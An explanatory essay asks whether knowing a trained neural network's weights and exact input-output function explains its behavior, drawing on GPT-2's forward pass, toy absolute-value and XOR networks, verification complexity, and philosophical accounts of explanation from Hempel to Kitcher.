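# Whether a trained network's exactly known input-output function explains its behavior

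## What is known when a network's weights are known

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic. It multiplies the input by stored numbers, called weights, sums the products, applies simple nonlinear functions to the sums, and repeats these steps many times. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs score well on some measure. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the measure is at first how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of the operations, together determine an output for every possible input. This mapping is the network's input-output function.

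Anyone who holds a network's weights can state its function exactly, but many people who hold them say they do not understand why their networks behave as they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have the weights and the architecture, can compute any output, and can alter any part of the network in mid-computation, yet still lack an understanding of the whole. They compare the situation to that of a physicist who knows everything about particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, reports a similar complaint made in 2015 by the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli. They observed that the builders of a network know all its connections, the behavior of each unit, the learning rule and the entire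 training history, but in their view the builders still had no real understanding of how the network works and no agreed test for having one. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether people who say they do not understand a network are missing a fact about it or have not settled what would count as understanding it.

### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A transformer produces its output in a forward pass, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The example used here is an invented short scene that mentions a woman called Helen in its first line and breaks off after the words "He held out the letter to". The figures below come from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI researchers described in 2019.

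A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The cuts need not follow meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

Each token number then selects one row of the embedding table, which is a table of weights. In the smallest GPT-2, each row holds 768 numbers, and the network adds a second row of 768 numbers that depends on the token's position in the text. At this point, the vector (the list of numbers) for "to" does not depend on the words around it.

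Twelve blocks of operations follow, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" has similarity scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with the three keys. After scaling and normalization, the weights are 30.9 percent on the value at "refund", 44.0 percent on the value at "order" and 25.1 percent on the value at "please" itself. In the scene with the letter, attention is how "Helen" can affect what comes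 after "to".

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both kinds of layer add their results to the incoming vector, so the vector at "to" accumulates changes through all twelve blocks.

At the end, the network scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the vector at the last position. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy vocabulary of four tokens, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. To write a longer text, the system appends one token to the input and runs the forward pass again.

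The whole composition fits on one line:

$$f_\theta(t_1,\dots,t_m)=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big[(B_{12}\circ\cdots\circ B_1)(E(t_1,\dots,t_m))\big]_m\Big)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the tokens, $E$ is the embedding step, $B_1$ to $B_{12}$ are the blocks, the subscript $m$ selects the last position, and $W_U$ is the table of output vectors. $\mathrm{LN}$ stands for layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Given a stack of vectors $X$, a block computes $Y = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X))$ and then outputs $Y + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(Y))$, where $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{FF}$ are the attention and feed-forward layers. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

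The line is short only because $\theta$ stands for all the weights, about 124 million of them in the smallest GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the original GPT-2 paper, gives 117 million, a figure OpenAI later attributed to a counting error. The embedding table, which covers a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, holds 38.6 million weights, nearly a third of the total. According to the configuration page from Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, GPT-2 by default uses this table both to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

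An input can be up to 1,024 tokens long, and each token is one of 50,257, so there are about 10^4,814 different full-length inputs. Nobody could list them all with their outputs, but the formula and the weights determine every output, and an ordinary laptop can compute any one of them in seconds.

### How exact the knowledge is

A network's exactly known function outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This is partly why a chatbot may give two different answers to the same question. The model card in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* shows five continuations of "Hello, I'm a language model,", one of which continues with "a language for thinking" and another with "a compiler library". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In the toy vocabulary above, the leading token's probability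 is 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. The random numbers come from a deterministic program. As Hydari and Iqbal stress, a user who fixes that program's state, along with the weights, the input and the numerical conditions, gets the same text again. A user can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding or temperature 0.

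Even greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers and rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Such differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest. When two candidates nearly tie, however, the differences can reverse their order, and the texts may diverge from that token on, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers and markedly unstable with BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026)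 describes the same divergence between processor types and proposes routines that add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the problem.

Batch size matters because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company substituted routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate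 test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

"The function the network computes" is slightly ambiguous. It can mean the formula in exact arithmetic, which no machine carries out, or the function that a particular machine computes with a particular number format and order of operations. Both are precisely defined. When the two rank different tokens first, engineers can trace the difference to a rounding step. This ambiguity is not why researchers say they do not understand a network, since they would say the same of a network whose output for a given input never varied.

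Access is a more serious limit. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights, but OpenAI has not released the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, and other developers also withhold those of their leading commercial models. Outsiders can only send these models inputs and collect the outputs. Even for GPT-2, OpenAI has not released the 40 gigabytes of web text it used to train the model.

### What there is to explain

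"Why does the network behave as it does?" can mean several things, depending on what is to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. The broken-off scene with Helen provides four examples. The scene resembles the passages in LAMBADA, a test in which the network must supply the missing last word of a passage. Human readers need at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word.

Suppose the missing word is "Helen" but GPT-2 gives the highest probability to "the". Someone may ask why "the" ranked above "Helen" for this particular input.

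Someone else may ask about a regularity across outputs. Radford and colleagues found that most of the largest GPT-2's errors on LAMBADA were words that could properly continue the sentence, just as "the" can follow "He held out the letter to". The question is why outputs have this property across a great many passages, including ones that nobody has tried.

A capacity is an ability to get a kind of task right. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the largest GPT-2 was correct in 52.66 percent of cases without any training on the test, compared with 19 percent for earlier language models. To do this, it has to use words far back in the passage, and one can ask how it does so.

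The fourth thing to explain is a failure. The words that GPT-2 wrongly predicted could continue the sentence but could not end it, and Radford and colleagues inferred that the model was not using the fact that the missing word was the last. Accuracy rose to 63.24 percent when they excluded very common words such as "the" from the possible answers, which supports the inference. (The smallest model scores 45.99 percent, presumably with the same exclusion.) Yet nothing in the input marks the next word as the last one. "The" is a mistake on the test but may be a good prediction by the standard of the training, which rewarded the network for predicting how web texts continue. Asking why a network fails therefore assumes a standard of success that the list of weights does not include.

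Researchers differ over what they want to explain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort methods of explanation partly by whether they address individual predictions or a model's overall behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly want to explain generalization, which is how a network succeeds on data that it was not trained on. This includes capacities and regularities, and makes any single output of minor importance.

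### What might count as an explanation

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical form all this takes. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds because addition fits the way prices combine into a bill. It may add digit by digit from the right, carrying as it goes, and it may do so with gears or transistors. Writers on neural networks often use the three levels, though they disagree about which one a network's matrix multiplications belong to.

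Much of the research on the "how" question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network's parts produce its behavior. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and they cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Researchers look for features, properties such as "there is a curve here" that correspond to directions in the space of the network's internal vectors, and for circuits, sets of connected features that carry out a task. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Some methods only record what happens inside the network, while others change a part and measure the effect. In the scene with the letter, for example, a researcher might replace the internal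 vector at "Helen" with one from a passage about "Alice" and see whether the prediction after "to" changes accordingly. The aim is to find a learned algorithm, a series of steps that one can describe without listing the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it is only a conjecture that such algorithms are simple enough for people to understand, and they think the field cannot succeed if the conjecture is false.

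On one view, an explanation needs nothing beyond the weights, because any output can be derived from them and the input. Other views add a requirement. The philosopher Frances Egan requires a mathematical function that we understood before we used it to describe the system. An explanation at Marr's computational level must say why computing this function serves the system's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a shorter description, but add that brevity is not enough, since a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. Chirimuuta adopts the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists should be able to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without performing the exact calculation. An explanation might also have to state generalizations that a description of the weights leaves out, or describe the network in terms of concepts, beliefs and goals.

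## The function a network computes and the procedures that compute it

The claim that we know exactly what a trained network computes conflates its input-output function, its forward pass, and its learned algorithm. The function is a set of input-output pairs, the forward pass is a procedure for producing each output, and the learned algorithm is what the forward pass carries out. Anyone who has the weights knows the function and the forward pass, but may not know the learned algorithm.

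In mathematics, two functions are the same if they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, however the outputs are computed. "Add 1, then double" and "double, then add 2" both pair 3 with 8 and 10 with 22. They agree on every other number too, so they are two rules for one function. Unlike a list of pairs, a rule also applies to numbers nobody has tried. For this reason, Egan writes in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* that theorists specify a function by a rule, typically an algorithm. The only rule that comes with GPT-2's weights is the forward pass.

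### Two networks for the absolute value

The absolute value of a number is its size without its sign, so |3| and |−3| are both 3. Two very small networks can compute it with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

$$A(x)=\operatorname{relu}(x)+\operatorname{relu}(-x)\qquad\qquad B(x)=2\operatorname{relu}(x)-x$$

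Networks A and B both compute the absolute value of an input x. Network A has two units. One passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, and the network adds the results. Network B has one unit and a skip connection, a path that carries the input around the unit to the output. B reverses the sign of every input, which is right for negative numbers, and adds 2x to correct the positive ones. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) builds test networks around A's formula. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses B's formula, with the 2 inside the unit, to express distances in a form that a verification program accepts.

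The outputs of A and B agree for every number. Since relu(x) − relu(−x) always equals x, one can put that difference in place of the last x in B's formula, and the result is A's formula. The intermediate values are not the same, however. At the input −3, A's units hold 0 and 3, while B's unit holds 0 and its skip connection carries −3. Deleting a part, which means replacing its contribution with 0, makes the difference visible in the outputs:

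| Network | Deleted part | Output at 3 | Output at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 3 | 3 |
| A | relu(x) | 0 | 3 |
| A | relu(−x) | 3 | 0 |
| B | none | 3 | 3 |
| B | relu(x) | −3 | 3 |
| B | skip connection | 6 | 0 |

Without relu(−x), A fails on every negative number. Without its only unit, B fails on every positive number, and without its skip connection, it fails on every number except 0.

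A lookup table is another way to compute the same function over a limited range. For the whole numbers from −100 to 100, it needs 201 rows, and the procedure is to find the row for the input and read off the entry. Erasing a row removes the output for one input and leaves the other 200 intact, because no two inputs share a row. The table has no entry for 101 or 2.5, and someone must first work out its entries by another method.

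Networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm. If B doubles the input before the unit rather than after it, the weights and one intermediate value change, but most people would describe the steps in the same way. A learned algorithm is therefore more specific than the function and less specific than the weights, and the weights don't determine how much less specific it should be.

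A and B also agree only in exact arithmetic. In a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504, A returns 40,000 for the input 40,000. B first doubles the input to 80,000, which is too large for the format, so the computer records it as infinity and B returns infinity. If "the function" means what a particular machine computes, the choice of procedure can change the function.

### What the forward pass leaves unknown

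A person who can run a procedure on any input may still not know simple facts about the function it computes, such as whether the output is ever negative. A's formula makes it plain that the output is never negative, because it adds two numbers that are never negative. B's formula requires checking two cases, because its single unit is either on or off. For positive inputs the output is 2x − x, which is x, and for negative inputs it is −x, which is also positive. A network with *n* such units can leave 2^*n* cases to check.

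Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied the general problem of deciding whether any input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network produce an output within other given linear limits. They argued that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, in this case by running the forward pass on a proposed input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

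The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the kind called 3-SAT consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find a choice of true and false for the variables that makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false and 1 − x for "not x". For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

$$y = 1-\operatorname{relu}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

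The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds the results for all the clauses, so with *n* clauses the output reaches *n* only if some choice solves the puzzle. Whoever builds this network has picked every weight and can say what every unit is for, but may still not know whether the output ever reaches *n*, since 100 variables allow about 10^30 choices. So a person can know the full algorithm, as well as the weights, and still not know a basic property of the function.

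The published proof had a gap because a network's inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but an input of 0.5 also meets their requirement. If every input is 0.5, every clause comes out true, because three halves add up to more than 1, and the network reaches *n* even for a puzzle that has no solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identified this flaw and repaired it. It also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP, which failed because a real number may be too long to write down. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

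NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, works through the on and off cases but can ignore many of the units. They ran it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Among other things, they proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and also notes that splitting into cases is often unnecessary. The theorem does not directly cover GPT-2, whose units are not ReLUs, and GPT-2 is vastly larger than the aircraft networks.

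The aircraft networks are the opposite case from the puzzle network. Katz and colleagues proved a property of the function without needing to find a learned algorithm, and they regard the structure of large networks as incomprehensible to people.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

People designed A and B by hand to make a point. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked for the same kind of difference in networks found by a search. Each network draws a picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center and returning a color. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows its outputs across its whole range of inputs. Each hidden unit's values also form an image, so one can see how the network builds the picture.

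One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favorites from 15 variants at a time, usually without a goal in mind. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

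The hidden units of the two networks did not match. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and later units build on it, with separate units for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct patterns in total. In the SGD-trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, many of them unlike any part of a skull, and nothing symmetric appears until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. Varying one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the SGD-trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always spoils the symmetry. Networks that produce images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

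The SGD-trained network may be just as orderly, but along directions that do not line up with single units. To check this, the researchers plotted the units' activity along its main directions of variation, but the plots looked only slightly tidier. They also changed weights in random directions, which still produced distortions. These checks cover only some of the alternatives. Unlike in the |x| case, the match between the two skulls is a close one at the points of a grid, and the networks may well disagree between those points or outside the frame. Strictly, then, the finding is that two networks with nearly the same function can differ greatly in how they compute it.

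Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models resemble the SGD-trained skull, with several mechanisms doing what one could do, but their evidence for this is weaker. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always gave the correct total of 9 for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but always answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for adding different things. However, a single adding procedure would give the same result if an earlier step misread the numbers of animals. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, and they accept that its correct answers do not show whether one mechanism has replaced several or whether several now work.

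### Thousands of algorithms for one network

The skull example involves two networks that compute roughly the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many algorithms fit a single network with fixed weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in more than one way. For instance, one can check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

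They first isolated and ran every part of the network that connects its inputs to its output. Of these parts, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to label the units with logical operations so that the labels always matched the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such labelings per part, about 45,500 in total.

Another approach in mechanistic interpretability starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. The field's standard test is to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. They found 159 ways of assigning intermediate values to groups of units that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm,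 so by this test the same forward pass carried out both.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeling, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but not to one. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced the output of those layers.

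These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two locations as two explanations, although a network might contain two copies. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so few cases could expose a wrong labeling. And a part that computes XOR when run alone may not be the part the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues recognize this last problem and suggest requiring an explanation to account for whatever it leaves out. Such a rule would probably eliminate many candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest candidate would be enough, since this did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also accept that tiny networks may be unrepresentative, but they ask anyone who thinks so to show why the problem would disappear in larger ones.

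Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single correct division into parts. They point out that biologists divide up the same system differently for different purposes, and that the divisions need not compete. If the same holds for networks, several algorithms could survive every reasonable test because more than one is correct, not because the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That view is easier to accept when the surviving algorithms describe the same steps in more or less detail than when they contradict each other about what a unit stands for, as many of the XOR labelings do. The weights don't determine which algorithm to give as the explanation, either for the XOR networks or for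 networks trained on modular addition, for which researchers have proposed rival algorithms.

### Which questions depend on the procedure

Many facts about a network depend only on the function it computes. Any network that computed the same function as GPT-2, whatever procedure it used, would get the same score on the test of missing last words and make the same errors, and most of its wrong words could also continue the sentence. The procedure matters for explaining how "Helen", many words back, affects the prediction after "to". Two networks could give "Helen" the same probability on every passage and still respond differently when a researcher replaces one of their internal vectors.

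Errors can still be evidence about the procedure. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms may produce different patterns of behavior. This works when the candidate procedures give different outputs on some input. For example, the input 101 distinguishes the lookup table from network A. In exact arithmetic, however, no input distinguishes A from B, so a researcher has to look inside them, damage them or train them further to tell them apart.

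A and B compute the same function, but the same further training can make them disagree on inputs it never included. Suppose training adjusts only the weights on the last step, which are 1 and 1 in A and 2 and −1 in B. Every training example is a positive number, and the target is a quarter of the input. In A, the unit for negative numbers outputs zero on every example, so its weight never changes, and the output at −3 is still 3. In B, both paths carry the same value on every example, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, until they are 1.625 and −1.375. Both networks now give a quarter of the input for positive numbers, but B's output at −3 has risen to 4.125.

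Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull study, ran a more demanding version of this test, comparing hand-built networks for |x| with SGD-trained networks of the same architecture. They trained each network on inputs from 0 upward, first toward a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1, and after 20 rounds they measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks kept the function much better, provided that the training moved in five or more small steps. This advantage disappeared when the target was a sawtooth wave, which does not share the symmetry of |x|, so the networks' internal organization protected the function only against changes that fit that organization.

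The skull networks behaved similarly. Lehman and Stanley trained them to open the mouth and close it again, using one region of the picture. After 30 rounds, the bred network's picture still closely resembled the original, while the SGD-trained network's had visibly degraded. When the target was a large X painted over one side of the skull, both pictures deteriorated badly.

These comparisons leave some room for doubt, because the bred and SGD-trained networks differ in more than their organization. For example, the SGD-trained networks in the skull test were larger. In a further experiment that comes closer to changing only the procedure, Lehman and Stanley added spare units to the bred networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures stayed the same. They then repeated the training for 10 rounds. The more spare units a network had, the more of its original picture it lost.

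## Whether deriving an output from the weights explains it

Anyone who has a network's weights can derive an output from them, even if researchers disagree about which algorithm the network has learned. Some philosophers hold that this derivation explains the output, however long it is. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue for this view in *What is Interpretability?*, in reply to a common worry that as medical AI networks become more accurate and complex, their advice becomes harder to explain. They think people who worry about this have confused explaining an output with understanding the explanation.

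### The argument that the weights explain

Erasmus and colleagues rely on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. The oldest is the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means "involving laws"), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 and Hempel developed in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). On this account, an explanation is a deduction from true premises, and at least one of the premises it needs is a law of nature. For example, the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close explain why a steel ball rolls across a table. Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers chance events, which it explains by using a statistical law and the facts of the case to show that the event was probable.

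The other two accounts concern causes. On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, an explanation shows which physical processes and interactions led to the event, as when two sound waves of opposite phase meet and cancel out. On the new mechanist account, which comes mainly from philosophers of biology, an explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, without leaving gaps. A textbook diagram of how cells make proteins is a typical example.

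The test case is a network that assigns mammograms one of four grades for breast tissue density. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 mammograms. On 8,977 test images, its grades matched those of expert radiologists 77 percent of the time.

Suppose the network grades an image as dense. For a deductive-nomological explanation, Erasmus and colleagues list every weight, the architecture and the numbers that encode the image, add the rule that the network picks the most probable grade, and deduce the grade. For a causal-mechanical explanation, they describe how signals pass from unit to unit. For a new mechanist explanation, they treat units and layers as the parts and see no need to describe the transistors. They use the inductive-statistical account to explain the network's accuracy instead,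 citing the training procedure and the training images.

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anything that meets the conditions of one of these accounts is an explanation.
2. The conditions concern only how the explaining statements relate to the explanandum, for instance whether they are true and entail it.
3. Adding true and relevant detail to the explaining statements does not break this relation.
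4. The weights, the architecture and the input stand in this relation to the output.
5. So the output is explainable, however many weights there are.

Erasmus and colleagues believe that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, an idea they call the indefeasibility thesis. Their reason is easy to see for deduction. If a law and some facts entail a conclusion, then a hundred laws that together entail that law, combined with the same facts, also entail the conclusion. Similarly, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a longer explanation may be worse, or even bad, but deny that it stops being an explanation.

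This part of the argument is hard to fault. It is less clear whether the weights meet the conditions, or whether meeting them is enough to explain the output.

### Whether weights can serve as laws

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez objects that weights are nothing like laws. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out any statement equivalent to a finite list of facts about particular things. A description of a trained network is such a list, since it gives the strength of each individual connection. Páez thinks this is enough to refute Erasmus and colleagues.

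They could reply that the deduction also uses a general premise, that for every possible image the network outputs whatever the formula gives. The premise covers images that nobody has taken, and it supports claims about what the network would have done with a different image. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel agreed that supporting such claims is a mark of a law, though he found them too problematic to use as an independent test. But the premise is only about one network and its copies, and one more step of training would make it false.

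One could instead count the weights among the particular facts and take the laws from the physics of computer chips. The deduction then contains real laws, but they are the same for every program on those chips, and Erasmus and colleagues wanted to leave the hardware out. So the derivation fits Hempel's account only awkwardly. This matters less than Páez suggests, because many explanations in biology and economics also use generalizations that have exceptions and hold only in a limited domain.

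Páez also argues that nobody can check whether such an explanation is true, because the weights in the hidden layers are inaccessible. As evidence, he notes that many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. But that is a problem only for someone who tries to infer the weights from data or behavior. It does not arise for GPT-2, whose weights are public, though it does for models whose developers withhold the weights.

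Páez's third objection is that networks have causes only by analogy. Salmon's account requires physical processes, but the steps of a forward pass are mathematical operations, and the same operations may use different parts of a chip on different runs. Yet each number in a running network is stored in some physical state, and researchers can change the output by replacing an internal vector. This looks like causation on any account that defines causes by the effects of interventions, and Páez says that such an account would have been a more natural choice for networks.

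### Derivations that do not explain

An old counterexample to Hempel's account of explanation casts doubt on whether deriving a fact is enough to explain it. The height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines entail the length of the pole's shadow and explain it. One can also deduce the height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and law, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

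A network's input or weights can likewise be deduced from its output without being explained by it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and outputs 6. One can deduce from the output and the weight that the input was 3, or from the output and the input that the weight is 2. The output explains neither, because the input came from a user and the weight came from training. The forward pass goes from causes to effect, so the flagpole example is not an objection to explaining outputs by weights. But it suggests that the derivation explains the output because it follows the causes, not just because it is valid.

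In the other counterexample, a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. The premises are true and entail the conclusion, but the spell made no difference. Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but that only a false premise, such as the claim that nothing but hexed salt dissolves, would stop it from being an explanation. Their reply doesn't address the usual version of the example, in which the only law is "all hexed salt dissolves". That law is true and the deduction needs it, yet most philosophers would not accept the result as an explanation.

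Some of an accurate network's complexity is irrelevant in this way to a single output, although Erasmus and colleagues say that the complexity is not irrelevant. If the scene with Helen's letter is 30 tokens long, GPT-2 uses only 30 of its 1,024 rows of position weights, and the 763,392 weights in the other rows could have any values without changing the prediction. In a network of ReLUs, whenever a unit outputs 0, the weights on its outgoing connections also make no difference to the network's output for that input. One can leave such weights out of the explanation, but this requires finding out which weights made a difference, which takes more than deriving the output. Many of the remaining weights probably make only a tiny difference.

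### Questions about what would have happened

The philosopher James Woodward proposed instead that an explanation should show how what it explains would have changed if the factors it mentions had been different. This requirement deals with both counterexamples. A shorter flagpole would cast a shorter shadow, but tilting a lamp to shorten the shadow would not change the flagpole's height. The salt would still have dissolved without the spell.

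The weights meet this standard extremely well, because one can run the forward pass to get the new output after any change to the input, a weight or an internal vector. Few explanations in science meet it nearly as well. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because they think it mixes up whether something is an explanation with how deep or satisfying it is. But his account arguably supports their position better than the four accounts they chose.

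Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes several questions that people can ask about a single output. For the scene with the letter, they could ask why GPT-2 ranked "the" above "Helen", why it predicted "the", or which small changes to the passage would have put "Helen" first. The second question in principle concerns everything that led to the prediction. The difficulty is that people can use the weights to answer only one of these questions at a time.

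One way to answer the question about small changes is to try them all. In a 30-token passage, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one token, which would take 17 days to try at one run per second, and about 1.1 trillion ways to replace two, which would take 35,000 years. A better search would be faster, but it would still produce a list of changes. The person who asked probably wants to know what the successful changes have in common, for instance that they all make it clearer who "he" is talking to. Páez similarly complains that when a method identifies which change to an input would reverse a decision, people learn how to change the output but not why it changes.

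### Too many premises for too few conclusions

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* ("ANN" stands for "artificial neural network"), Prasetya (2022) accepts that the argument works on all four accounts but presents a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which it fails. On Kitcher's account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks and instructions for filling them. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, masses, positions, velocities and forces fill the blanks, and the same few laws yield the orbits of planets, the tides and the path of a cannonball.

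On Kitcher's account, a set of argument patterns explains more if it yields a wider range of conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions for filling them in. Strictness rules out patterns that fit anything, such as "All A are B, this is A, so this is B".

Prasetya applies these criteria to the mammogram network. Its filling instructions are strict, because only the pixel values of an image can go into the blanks. But if every weight is a premise, there are far too many premises, since a standard network of this design has about 11 million weights. The conclusions are all about the density of breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that the network offers no unifying explanation unless the weights follow from a smaller set of principles. Joining all the premises into one would not help, in Prasetya's view, because that only changes the wording.

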